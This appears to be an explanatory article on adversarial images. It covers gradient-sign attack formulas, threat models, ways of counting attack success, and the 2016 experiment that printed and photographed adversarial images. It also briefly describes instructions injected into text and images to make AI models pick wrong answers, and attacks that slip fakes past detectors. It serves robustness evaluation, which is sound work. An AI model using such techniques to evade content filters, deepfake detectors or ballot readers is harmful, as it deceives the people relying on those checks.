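# How often adversarial images fool a classifier, and how the answer depends on what the attacker may choose

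## Adversarial images and what is assumed about the attacker

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as "hamster", "washing machine" or "stop sign". An adversarial image is a picture built to make a classifier choose a wrong category. The attacker usually starts with an ordinary photograph and alters its pixels, often so slightly that a person comparing the two versions sees no difference. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such alterations for neural networks in 2013, and related tricks against spam filters go back to 2004.

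How often adversarial images fool a classifier depends on the classifier, the method of attack, and what the attacker may choose. An attacker who must disguise one particular photograph has a harder job than one who may try thousands and keep any that fool the classifier.

### What a classifier puts out

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common size for classifiers, therefore contains 150,528 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a probability for each category on its list, and the probabilities add up to 1. The category with the highest probability is the top-1 prediction, and its probability is the classifier's confidence. A confident prediction can still be wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found in *Explaining and Harnessing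 Adversarial Examples* that several kinds of model gave wrong labels to altered images with high confidence.

Much of the research uses ImageNet, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes as a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled images in more than 20,000 categories. Researchers mostly work with a subset of 1,000 categories that was used in an annual contest from 2010. Many of these categories are similar, including several breeds of sled dog, so a wrong label can still be close to the right one. The contest therefore also used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) counts only when the true category is missing from the five most probable ones. A top-5 error is harder for an attacker to cause, since the true category must drop below five others instead of one.

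### An attack always returns an image

An attack procedure is an algorithm that takes a picture, called the source image, and returns an altered version. It always returns an image, but the classifier may still label that image correctly. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls every image its methods generate adversarial, though it stresses that none of them guarantees a misclassification. Goodfellow (2018) explains this usage in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a published lecture. If only the images that fool the classifier counted as adversarial, the error rate on adversarial images would be 100 per cent by definition.

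Papers define "adversarial image" differently, however. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives a formal definition under which an altered image counts only if the classifier gets it wrong. A footnote adds that papers differ on whether the classifier must also have labelled the source image correctly. Suppose a procedure returns 100 altered pictures and 30 of them fool the classifier. Only those 30 are adversarial images under the narrow definition, but all 100 are under the broad one, which includes failed attempts. The broad definition is better for measuring how often attacks succeed because it keeps the 70 failures in the count.

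### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could simply paste a dog over a cat, but a classifier that then labeled the image "dog" would be correct. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any number in the grid may change. With ε = 8, a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker may change every pixel at once, as long as each value stays within this limit.

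Mathematicians call this measure of change the L∞ or maximum norm. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes two common alternatives. L0 counts the pixels that have changed, regardless of how much each changed, while L2 is straight-line distance, which stays small when many pixels change a little. Some papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.03. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures in ten categories. Kurakin and colleagues tried budgets from 2 to 128 and then kept to 16 or less, reasoning that people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if at all.

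Goodfellow says the purpose of ε is to ensure that researchers still know the right label for an altered image, and that reading it as a threshold of visibility is a common misconception. If the change is small enough, an altered picture of a hamster still shows a hamster, so the researcher can reuse the old label without asking a person to look at every new image. ε is also a poor measure of what people see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but, for most pictures, a large one by any of these measures.

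Why should a few units out of 255 matter at all? Goodfellow and colleagues answer with the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. The attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so that every change pushes the total the same way. With n input numbers and weights of average size m, the total rises by

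$$\varepsilon \, m \, n$$

and this grows with the number of inputs although no input has moved by more than ε. Take a picture of 150,528 numbers, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 1. The total rises by about 1,505. If the changes of plus or minus 1 were random, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically shift by about 4. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the common designs behave enough like one for the same trick to work. The argument has not closed the matter. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that the field has struggled to understand fully why these weaknesses exist, and that even the neatly defined problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved.

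### Three ways to compute the change

Kurakin and colleagues compared three attacks that share the same raw material. Write X for the source image and p(y|X) for the probability that the classifier assigns to class y. The cost of class y is

$$J(X, y) = -\log p(y \mid X)$$

The cost is close to zero when the classifier gives class y a probability near 1, and it rises as that probability falls. A probability of 0.9 gives a cost of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient of the cost, written ∇J, has one entry for each number in the picture, which is the rate at which the cost would change if that number increased. The attacks use only the sign of each entry, which determines whether to raise or lower that number.

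The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$X^{adv} = X + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

Every number with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss for the true class. This needs only one backward pass through the network. It relies on the loss rising in roughly a straight line over the whole distance. If it doesn't, the step can produce an image that is useless to the attacker.

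The basic iterative method takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient after each:

$$X_0^{adv} = X, \qquad X_{N+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\big\{ X_N^{adv} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{true})\big) \big\}$$

Here α is the step size. The clipping function keeps each number within ε of its value in the source image and within the range from 0 to 255. With ε = 16, for example, a source value of 250 may end between 234 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps for ε = 16 and 10 steps for ε = 8. That is enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its permitted range, and few enough to keep the amount of computation manageable. A pixel can move up in some steps and down in others, so the final change is finer than the uniform jump of the fast method. Projected gradient descent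 (PGD), a well-known later attack, repeats the same kind of step and brings the image back within the permitted limits each time.

Both of these methods push the image away from the true class and leave open which wrong label comes out. On ImageNet the outcome can be as dull as one breed of sled dog in place of another. To get more interesting mistakes, Kurakin and colleagues devised the least-likely-class method, which first looks up the class with the lowest probability for the source image and then steps towards it:

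$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_y \, p(y \mid X)$$

$$X_0^{adv} = X, \qquad X_{N+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\big\{ X_N^{adv} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X_N^{adv}, y_{LL})\big) \big\}$$

Because of the minus sign, each step is meant to lower the loss for the chosen class and so raise its probability. For a well-trained classifier, the least likely class is usually very different from the true one, such as an aeroplane for a picture of a dog. The method always targets the least likely class, even if the attacker would prefer another. If the classifier does not label the altered image an aeroplane, it may still label it something other than a dog, which is enough for an attacker who needs only a mistake.

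None of the three formulas includes a test of whether the finished image fools the classifier. An attacker who has the classifier can run that test separately and discard the failures, if the attacker is allowed to use another image instead.

### The threat model as a list of choices

A threat model is the set of assumptions about an attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. To understand how often an attack succeeds, it helps to divide the threat model further into individual choices and identify whether the attacker, the defender or chance makes each one.

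Researchers leave the source image to chance more often than any other choice the attacker could make. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the literature on defences against small perturbations and found that in nearly every paper the attacker starts from an image drawn at random from the data. Serban and colleagues distinguish which input the attacker wants misclassified from which wrong label the attacker wants, but they set the choice of input aside because most attacks in the literature start from one image drawn from the data.

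An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any incorrect label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. Goodfellow gives the example of a door with face recognition, where an intruder gets in only if the system mistakes them for someone with permission to enter. The distinction disappears when a classifier has only two labels. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors? (2026)* concerns programs that label pictures as fake or authentic, so the only possible mistake about a fake is to label it authentic, which is what its maker wants.

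The choice of method depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and can compute the gradients in the three formulas directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters, but the term covers a wide range of situations, and Goodfellow complains that authors use it inconsistently. Some black-box attackers can submit pictures and see the model's probabilities, while others see only the winning label. Others cannot submit test pictures at all, so they build their images on a surrogate model of their own and hope that the images transfer, meaning that they also fool the victim's model.

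Researchers disagree about which of these attackers to assume. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should withstand someone who knows exactly how it works, an old rule in cryptography known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Fenaux and colleagues object that white-box attacks are unrealistic against most real systems, whose owners guard the parameters closely. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a white-box test measures the most damage an attacker could do, including after a leak, while a transfer test measures what an outsider could do today.

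Attackers can make as many attempts as they like on their own computer, but the defender can cap the number of submissions to the victim's system. A cap does little against an attacker who has already found a working image because, as Goodfellow notes, the attacker can send that image repeatedly.

The form of the input also matters. An attacker may be able to submit an image file and control every pixel, or may have to hold a printed picture in front of a camera. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of permitted input, ranging from a given picture with an undetectable change to any picture at all.

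The outcome also depends on who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a procedure first, the defender can train the classifier on its output, and Goodfellow observes that the defender then usually wins. If the defender commits first, the attacker can tailor the attack to the finished classifier, which Goodfellow regards as the main reason the problem remains unsolved. Fenaux and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which an attacker who relies on transfer moves at the same time as the defender, because neither has seen what the other has done.

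### One photograph or a whole collection

Two examples from Gilmer and colleagues show the effect of a single entry on this list. In both, someone tries to get a picture past a social network's automatic filter. A harasser wants to post specific compromising pictures of a specific person, who must remain recognisable. A "content troll" wants to post something objectionable and does not care what.

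Suppose the harasser has one photograph and the troll has 10,000, and both use the same attack with the same budget, which fools the filter on one photograph in a hundred. Although the filter is equally good in both cases, the harasser will very probably fail, while the troll can expect about 100 pictures that would get through and needs only one.

The troll still has to find out which pictures get past the filter. If the troll has the filter's parameters, this takes some computing time at home, and the first upload succeeds. Otherwise the troll has to test pictures by uploading them, which takes about 100 attempts on average. If the site closes an account after five rejected uploads, the troll then has about a 5 per cent chance of getting a picture through on that account.

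## What counts as a success, and out of how many

When an attack fools a classifier on one photograph in a hundred, the hundred may include photographs that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway. Researchers differ on whether to count those, and the choice can change the reported rate by many percentage points even with the same attack and classifier.

### Four groups of images

Suppose a researcher runs the classifier on N clean test images, then runs it again on the same images after the attack. Each image falls into one of four groups, whose sizes are a, b, c and d.

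| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | a | b |
| **Wrong when clean** | c | d |

Clean accuracy is A = (a + b)/N. Papers describe the effect of the attack with four other quantities. The error rate on adversarial images, E, and the drop in accuracy, D, are

$$E = \frac{b+d}{N}, \qquad D = A - (1 - E) = \frac{b-c}{N}$$

Robust accuracy, R, and the attack success rate among images that the classifier first got right, S, are

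$$R = \frac{a}{N}, \qquad S = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

It follows directly that

$$R = A\,(1 - S)$$

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) use this equation to separate two reasons for low robust accuracy: the classifier may be easy to fool, or it may have been inaccurate before the attack.

The drop in accuracy gives the success rate only under a condition. Since b = ND + c,

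$$S = \frac{D}{A} + \frac{c}{N A}$$

If the attack corrects no existing errors, c is zero and S is simply D/A. In that case R also equals 1 − E.

If a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 images right when they are clean and 200 right after the attack, and the attack corrects no errors, then a = 200, b = 600, c = 0 and d = 200. The error rate on adversarial images is 80 per cent, accuracy has dropped by 60 points, and the attack success rate is 600 out of 800, or 75 per cent. Two papers that report 80 per cent and 75 per cent may therefore have found the same result.

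Now suppose that 20 of the 200 images that are right after the attack were wrong before it. The error rate is still 80 per cent, and the drop in accuracy is still 60 points. But the attack has fooled the classifier on 620 of the 800 images, so the success rate is 77.5 per cent, and robust accuracy is 18 per cent instead of 20.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this gap in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. For some tests they had only the altered images, so they estimated the success rate as D/A, taking the clean accuracy from a similar set of pictures. They then compared this estimate with the true rate for 36 classifiers and 19 attacks for which they had the originals. The estimate was too low by 3.09 points on average. Their attacks, such as laying a pattern of shapes over the picture, do not use the classifier's gradients and occasionally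 correct a wrong label by chance. An attack that steps away from the true class is much less likely to do that.

The count also depends on the definition of an adversarial image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three definitions from earlier theoretical work. Under "prediction change", an altered image counts as a success if the classifier labels it differently from the source image, even if the new label is correct. In the example with 20 corrections, this gives at least 640 successes, and 820 if every image in group d moved from one wrong label to another. Under "corrupted instance", an altered image counts if the classifier's label differs from the true label of the source image, which gives 800. "Error region" compares the classifier's label with the true label of the altered image, which also gives 800 if the picture still shows the same thing. The three counts are nearly equal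 when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small, but a clean accuracy of 80 per cent is low enough for them to differ.

Papers use the term "attack success rate" for rates with different denominators. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against the recognition of radar images, uses "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" interchangeably, and divides by the number of images that the classifier got right before the attack. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) also reports an attack success rate but divides by all images. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of programs that read marks on ballot papers, also divides by all images when it converts another defence's robust accuracy of 70.69 per cent into an attack success rate of 29.31 per cent. If that defended classifier had got 90 per cent of the clean images right, the attack success rate among those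 images would be about 21 per cent.

Whether a success rate is high depends on what the classifier is used for. *Busting the Paper Ballot* gives the example of a two-candidate race in which the leader has 41.5 per cent of ballots, the trailing candidate has 39.5 per cent, and 12 per cent are blank. The attacker prints ballots on which the machine misreads the trailing candidate's empty bubble as filled 10 per cent of the time. Some blank ballots then count as votes for the trailing candidate, and some of the leader's ballots appear to contain two votes. The calculation assumes that 30 per cent of the leader's voters whose ballots are misread this way submit them anyway, which cancels their votes. The trailing candidate wins by 40.7 per cent to 40.3 per cent.

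### Leaving out images that were already wrong

If a classifier gets 80 per cent of clean images right, an "attack" that returns every image unchanged will show a 20 per cent error rate, but its success rate among images first classified correctly will be zero. Counting only those images excludes errors that the attacker did not cause. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks AI models through their audio input, defines its success rate this way because baseline errors would otherwise inflate it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, likewise tested their ImageNet attacks only on 1,000 images that the classifier got right. The classifier's top-1 accuracy was low enough that an attack that accepts any wrong label would otherwise have looked artificially successful.

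The drawback is that each classifier then has its own set of test images. Suppose classifiers X and Y face the same attack on the same 1,000 pictures. Before the attack, Y gets 600 right, and X gets the same 600 right plus 300 harder ones. After the attack, each still gets 240 of the shared 600 right, and X also gets 30 of its extra 300 right.

| | Right when clean | Right after the attack | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
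|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 900 | 270 | 70% | 27% |
| **Y** | 600 | 240 | 60% | 24% |

X does as well as Y on the shared pictures and better on the rest, yet the attack success rate makes X look easier to fool. The 300 harder pictures count against X because it classified them correctly before the attack, while Y's errors on them are excluded from the calculation.

Clean and robust accuracy are both calculated over all the images, so reporting them together avoids the problem. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes this as standard practice. Another remedy is to test only on images that every classifier gets right. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues did this with seven classifiers, leaving 19,025 photographs. All seven are then tested on the same images, but only on those easy enough for the weakest classifier, and the rates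 may not hold for harder ones.

### What the attacker needs the classifier to answer

If an attack changes a classifier's first choice from the correct "Siberian husky" to "malamute" and leaves "Siberian husky" in second place, it causes a top-1 error but no top-5 error. No formula converts a top-1 attack success rate into a top-5 one, because the denominator also changes, since a classifier gets more clean images right under the top-5 measure. Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier that Carlini and Wagner attacked, has a top-5 accuracy of 96 per cent.

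Ozbulak and colleagues measured how often attacks on ImageNet produce near misses like the husky. They built adversarial images using one classifier and collected 289,244 that fooled another. In 71 per cent of cases, the wrong label had already been among the five most probable for the source image. Of the adversarial images made from pictures of dogs and other canines, 84.6 per cent were classified as a different canine. Canines make up 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the figure would have been about 13 per cent if the labels had been spread evenly over the wrong categories. For birds, it was 71.4 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for an even spread.

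An attack that fools a classifier on 50 pictures out of 100 might therefore give only 14 or 15 of them a label from outside the classifier's original top five. Ozbulak and colleagues doubt that mistaking one brown dog for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. But their procedure may have raised the share of near misses, because it stopped each attack at the first success, which favours the closest wrong label.

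An attacker who needs one particular wrong label has a harder task still. Carlini and Wagner measured how much harder by choosing the target label in three ways. In their "average case", the target is a random wrong label. They also attack towards every wrong label in turn, and report the easiest as the "best case" and the hardest as the "worst case". (Kurakin and colleagues instead use "average case" to mean that the source images are drawn at random.) The table gives the success rates of the two gradient sign methods on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner approximated the easiest and hardest targets by trying 100 wrong labels.

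| Method | Images | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast (one step)** | MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| | ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| **Iterative (many steps)** | MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | ImageNet | 100% | 99% | 98% |

These figures describe undefended classifiers of 2016. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as a success however much it changed the image, so the zeros mean that the fast method never reached the hardest label with a change of any size. On ImageNet, the same method succeeds 100 per cent of the time when the attacker chooses the wrong label, but 2 per cent when the label is chosen at random. Recomputing the gradient after each small step nearly eliminates this difference.

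With a strong method, a harder target label requires a larger change to the image but doesn't lower the success rate. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded every time, whether the target was the easiest label, a random one or the hardest. On ImageNet, the largest change to any pixel value averaged about 1, 1.5 and 2.6 units out of 255, respectively.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer classifiers, including hardened ones. For each target label j, they attack a pool of images that neither belong to class j nor already receive that label, since such images would count as successes without any change. If the pool contains N_j images, the success rate for that target is

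$$S_j = \frac{\text{images in the pool that receive label } j \text{ after the attack}}{N_j}$$

This pool can include images that the classifier had already given some other wrong label, so the denominator differs from that of S.

They then compared how much a picture must change for 90 per cent of attacks to succeed, using the mean squared change to its pixel values. Targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times as much change as untargeted ones when averaged over all target labels, and 3.0 to 6.5 times as much for the hardest label. Because this measure squares each change, the typical change to a pixel value was only about 1.5 to 2 times as large on average, and 1.7 to 2.5 times for the hardest label. Their theory predicts that the ratio of mean squared changes falls as pictures get larger. For photographs of seeds, the average ratio fell from 3.8 at 64 pixels square to 2.3 at 400. It fell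 from 3.6 to 2.6 for photographs of food but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 for AI-generated pictures, which they attribute to numerical noise when the changes become extremely small.

The direction of the error matters even when a classifier has only two possible answers. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) tested an attack on a program that separates real pictures from fake ones, using only pictures the program had classified correctly before the attack. The attack made 45 of 117 fakes (38 per cent) pass as real, but none of 122 real pictures pass as fake. A combined rate of 19 per cent would mislead both someone trying to pass off a fake and someone trying to discredit a real photograph.

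### When a stronger attacker seems to do worse

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no change within the budget produces an error. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers run several strong attacks and count an image as robust if all of them fail. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because an untried attack might still succeed.

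A faulty attack can make measured robustness far higher than true robustness, and this is sometimes visible in the results. Gilmer and colleagues use the term hardness inversion for cases where a paper reports higher robustness against a strictly more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. Extra options cannot lower the best success rate an attacker could achieve, because the attacker doesn't have to use them. An attacker who has the model's parameters can still run a black-box attack, one who accepts any wrong label can aim for a particular one, and one with a budget of 16 can stay within 8. If the measured success rate falls, the test of the stronger attacker has missed images that this attacker could have used.

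A common cause is gradient masking, in which the gradient gives the attack no useful direction even though small changes to the image would fool the classifier. *Busting the Paper Ballot* traces one case to rounding. Some of the ballot-reading models produced probabilities so close to 1 and 0 that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradient of the loss zero. The attack changes the picture according to the sign of the gradient, so a zero gradient leaves the picture unchanged. With one network, this happened at the first step for all 500 filled and all 500 empty bubbles in the test. With another, the attack's success should have risen steadily with the budget but did not. A different loss function solved the problem.

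Carlini and Wagner had found much the same fault in 2016. A training method called defensive distillation appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because in most cases it made the gradients too small for 32-bit numbers to represent. Carlini and Wagner used a loss function that avoids this rounding, and their attacks succeeded on every image.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a case in which the usually weaker kind of attack was more successful. It tests defences that compress and rebuild a picture before the classifier receives it. One of them, Hyperprior, performed well against attackers who computed gradients through the compression step, but its robust accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks, which need no gradients from the defence.

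Carlini and colleagues turned the idea into a set of routine checks:

- Attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one.
- A larger budget should raise the success rate, and a very large one should push accuracy down to random guessing.
- Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that do not.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference once the attack has run long enough.

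They also advise comparing attacks image by image, since a higher average can hide pictures that only the weaker attack fools.

Papers from 2026 still use these checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a defence, varies the number of attack steps from 1 to 200 and the budget from 2/255 to 64/255. Its classifiers are less accurate against 100 steps than against 20, and a black-box attack fools them less often than any of the white-box attacks, as it should. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's responses to small random changes. SPSA was the weaker attack on all but one type of classifier, and the paper concludes that the exception masks its gradients.

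A test can pass the checks and still be unsound. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks without gradients usually do badly against classifiers that add randomness to their computations. Even a poorly tuned gradient attack could do better than a gradient-free one on such a classifier. That ranking would look correct even though both attacks had failed on images where a better attack would succeed.

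### Several versions of the same image

An attacker who can run several attacks needs only one of them to work on a given image. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as a success if any attack on it fools the classifier, then averaging over the images. The success rate of the single best attack is lower than this average whenever another attack works on an image where the best one fails.

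Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, report success both per sample and per candidate, where a candidate is one altered version of a sample. Their samples are text or image tasks for AI models that choose between given options. For images, suppose that n pictures were right when clean and that picture i has K_i altered versions. Write s_ij = 1 if version j of picture i fools the classifier, and 0 if it does not. The two rates are

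$$S_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad S_{\text{candidate}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i K_i}$$

Suppose ten pictures have four versions each, and 12 of the 40 versions fool the classifier. The rate per candidate is 30 per cent. If the 12 successes are all the versions of three pictures, the rate per image is also 30 per cent. If four pictures have two successes each and another four have one each, the rate per image is 80 per cent. The rate per candidate is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how the successes are spread over the pictures.

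Lan and colleagues' results lie between these extremes. In one test on text, they added an instruction to select a wrong answer, using four different wordings. The wordings caused a model called Jev to make errors on 15, 22, 23 and 32 per cent of samples, and at least one wording worked on 46 per cent. If the wordings had worked independently, the combined figure would have been about 65 per cent, so they tended to succeed on the same samples. Jev gave the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted on 42 per cent. For pictures, Lan and colleagues draw the instruction on the image in four positions and three sizes. This makes 12 versions of each wording, so the success rate of a single version could differ much more from the rate at which at least one version works.

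The rate per image applies to an attacker who can find out which version works before using it, or who can keep trying until one does. An attacker who must send a single version without knowing whether it works should expect to succeed at the rate per candidate.

More versions also make it more likely that an alteration has changed the correct answer. When Lan and colleagues edited the text of a task, they had two other AI models answer the edited version without seeing the original answer. They counted a success only if both models still gave that answer. With this check, Jev's error rate fell from 69.7 to 36.6 per cent of samples, so nearly half of the apparent successes failed it.

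### Success on a surrogate first

An attacker who relies on transfer can test every image on the surrogate at home and throw away those that fail. The useful figure for this attacker is the conditional transfer probability, the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim's model:

$$P(\text{victim fooled} \mid \text{surrogate fooled}) = \frac{P(\text{both fooled})}{P(\text{surrogate fooled})}$$

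Suppose 200 of 1,000 adversarial images fool the surrogate, and 60 of those also fool the victim. Of the 800 that fail on the surrogate, 10 fool the victim. The plain transfer rate is 70 out of 1,000, or 7 per cent, while the conditional rate is 60 out of 200, or 30 per cent. The conditional rate is higher for the same attack because the attacker skips images that were unlikely to work.

Lee and colleagues tested attacks on detectors of fake pictures and report how often each attack fooled the target, both as a share of all pictures and as a share of those that fooled a surrogate. They used 710 fakes and two surrogates, and counted a surrogate success if either one was fooled. An attack called TI-FGSM fooled a surrogate on 91.4 per cent of the pictures. It fooled the target on 15.1 per cent of all pictures and 16.5 per cent of those that fooled a surrogate. These figures imply that almost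 every picture that fooled the target had also fooled a surrogate. Most of the other attacks they compare in this way, including their own, fooled a surrogate every time, so the two rates are equal, at 39.6 per cent for their own attack and 6.8 per cent for an older one.

These rates count all 710 pictures, including any that the target had mislabelled before the attack. Two methods that never fooled a surrogate still score 0.3 per cent on the target, or about two pictures. The formula cannot separate such cases from fakes that the target would have labelled real without an attack. Ozbulak and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring both classifiers to label the source image correctly.

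Kurakin and colleagues' destruction rate is also conditional, since it counts only images that fooled the classifier before being printed and photographed. Transferability at k is more selective than testing on a surrogate, because the attacker ranks the images by how likely they are to transfer and uses only the top k.

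## The 2016 photograph experiment: random images against selected ones

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a mobile phone, and tested whether the photographs fooled a classifier. Discarding images that had failed in an earlier test raised the success rate of one attack but lowered that of two others, although an attacker would expect it to raise all three.

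The paper appeared online in July 2016 and at a 2017 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. According to its abstract, earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker could feed data directly into the classifier. An attacker whose images must pass through a camera has less control, because a camera does not reproduce every pixel value exactly.

### The attacks on image files

Kurakin and colleagues first ran their three attacks on image files, without photographing them. They tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, on all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which the classifier had not seen in training. They included every picture in the results, even those that Inception v3 had misclassified before the attack.

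Even at the smallest budget, ε = 2, the fast method halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40 per cent. Accuracy then changed little until ε = 32, after which it fell towards zero at ε = 128, where the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. The plateau occurs because the method takes a single step that moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget. An attacker who is allowed 32 and runs it once therefore doesn't get the less distorted image that a budget of 2 would have produced.

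On image files, the least-likely-class method was the strongest of the three at the budgets that matter in practice, and the fast method was the weakest. The least-likely-class method made the classifier mislabel most pictures even at small budgets. The basic iterative method caused more errors than the fast method at budgets below 48 and then stopped improving.

### Print, photograph, crop, classify again

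For the camera test, they printed clean and adversarial versions of the same pictures in pairs, several pairs to a sheet, with a QR code in each corner of the sheet. They used a Ricoh office printer at 600 dots per inch. They photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. A program found the QR codes, corrected the perspective and cut out each picture at its original size. If the program could not read all four codes, they discarded the whole photograph, which typically removed 3 to 6 per cent of the images. Finally, they ran Inception v3 on the image files and the cropped photographs.

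The experimenters deliberately left the lighting, angle and distance uncontrolled to find out whether small variations in them would destroy a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values.

The clean picture beside each adversarial one is the most useful part of the design, because it shows how often the camera causes an error without any attack. That rate depends heavily on the set-up, so a clean error rate from somebody else's printer and camera would be a poor baseline. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed prints of 20 clean ImageNet pictures under five levels of light and tested 12 model configurations on the photographs. With small prints and a wide view, average accuracy was 53.9 per cent. Zooming in raised it to 60.9 per cent, using larger prints to 86.3 per cent,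 and doing both to 87.6 per cent.

Photographing a screen can reduce accuracy even more. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed clean pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with a camera on automatic exposure. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common classifier, fell from 86.3 to 32.2 per cent. In the 2016 experiment, photographing the clean prints lowered Inception v3's accuracy by only 5 to 9 points on the randomly chosen pictures used with ε = 16.

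### How they chose the 102 pictures

For each method and each budget (2, 4, 8 and 16), Kurakin and colleagues ran the camera test twice, with 102 pictures each time.

In the average case, the experimenters chose the pictures at random. This represents an attacker who cannot choose which picture the classifier has to mislabel.

The prefiltered case used only pictures that Inception v3 had labelled correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack, by both the top-1 and the top-5 measure. It also required a confidence of at least 0.8. This represents an attacker who has the model's parameters, tests many pictures privately and prints only the most promising. The victim then takes a new photograph, which the attacker cannot test in advance.

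The paper is inconsistent about the confidence threshold. The main text applies it to the classifier's top prediction for an image, without limiting it to adversarial images, while the caption of the results table mentions confidence only for the adversarial ones. A threshold on the adversarial version selects attacks that worked very well on the digital image, whereas one on the clean version also selects pictures that the classifier finds easy.

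The same filter also selects a different set of pictures for each attack. With ε = 16, the least-likely-class method pushed the true label out of the top five for 99 per cent of the random pictures, so nearly every picture classified correctly when clean would meet the requirement of being misclassified afterwards. The fast method left the true label in the top five for 59 per cent, so its filter passes a much smaller group of pictures, those that could be altered to fool the classifier even with a fairly crude attack.

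### What the photographs showed

The table gives the share of adversarial images that received a wrong top-1 label with ε = 16. In the prefiltered case, the error rate on files was 100 per cent by design.

| Method | Files, average case | Photographs, average case | Photographs, prefiltered case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 63.7% | 63.6% | 94.9% |
| **Basic iterative** | 71.6% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
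| **Least-likely class** | 99.0% | 40.0% | 12.5% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the methods. The least-likely-class method's success rate fell from almost 100 per cent to 40 per cent, while the fast method's error rate hardly changed. Filtering widened the gap. It raised the fast method's error rate by 31 points and lowered the basic iterative method's by 11 and the least-likely-class method's by 27.5. Both iterative methods also show this drop at every smaller budget.

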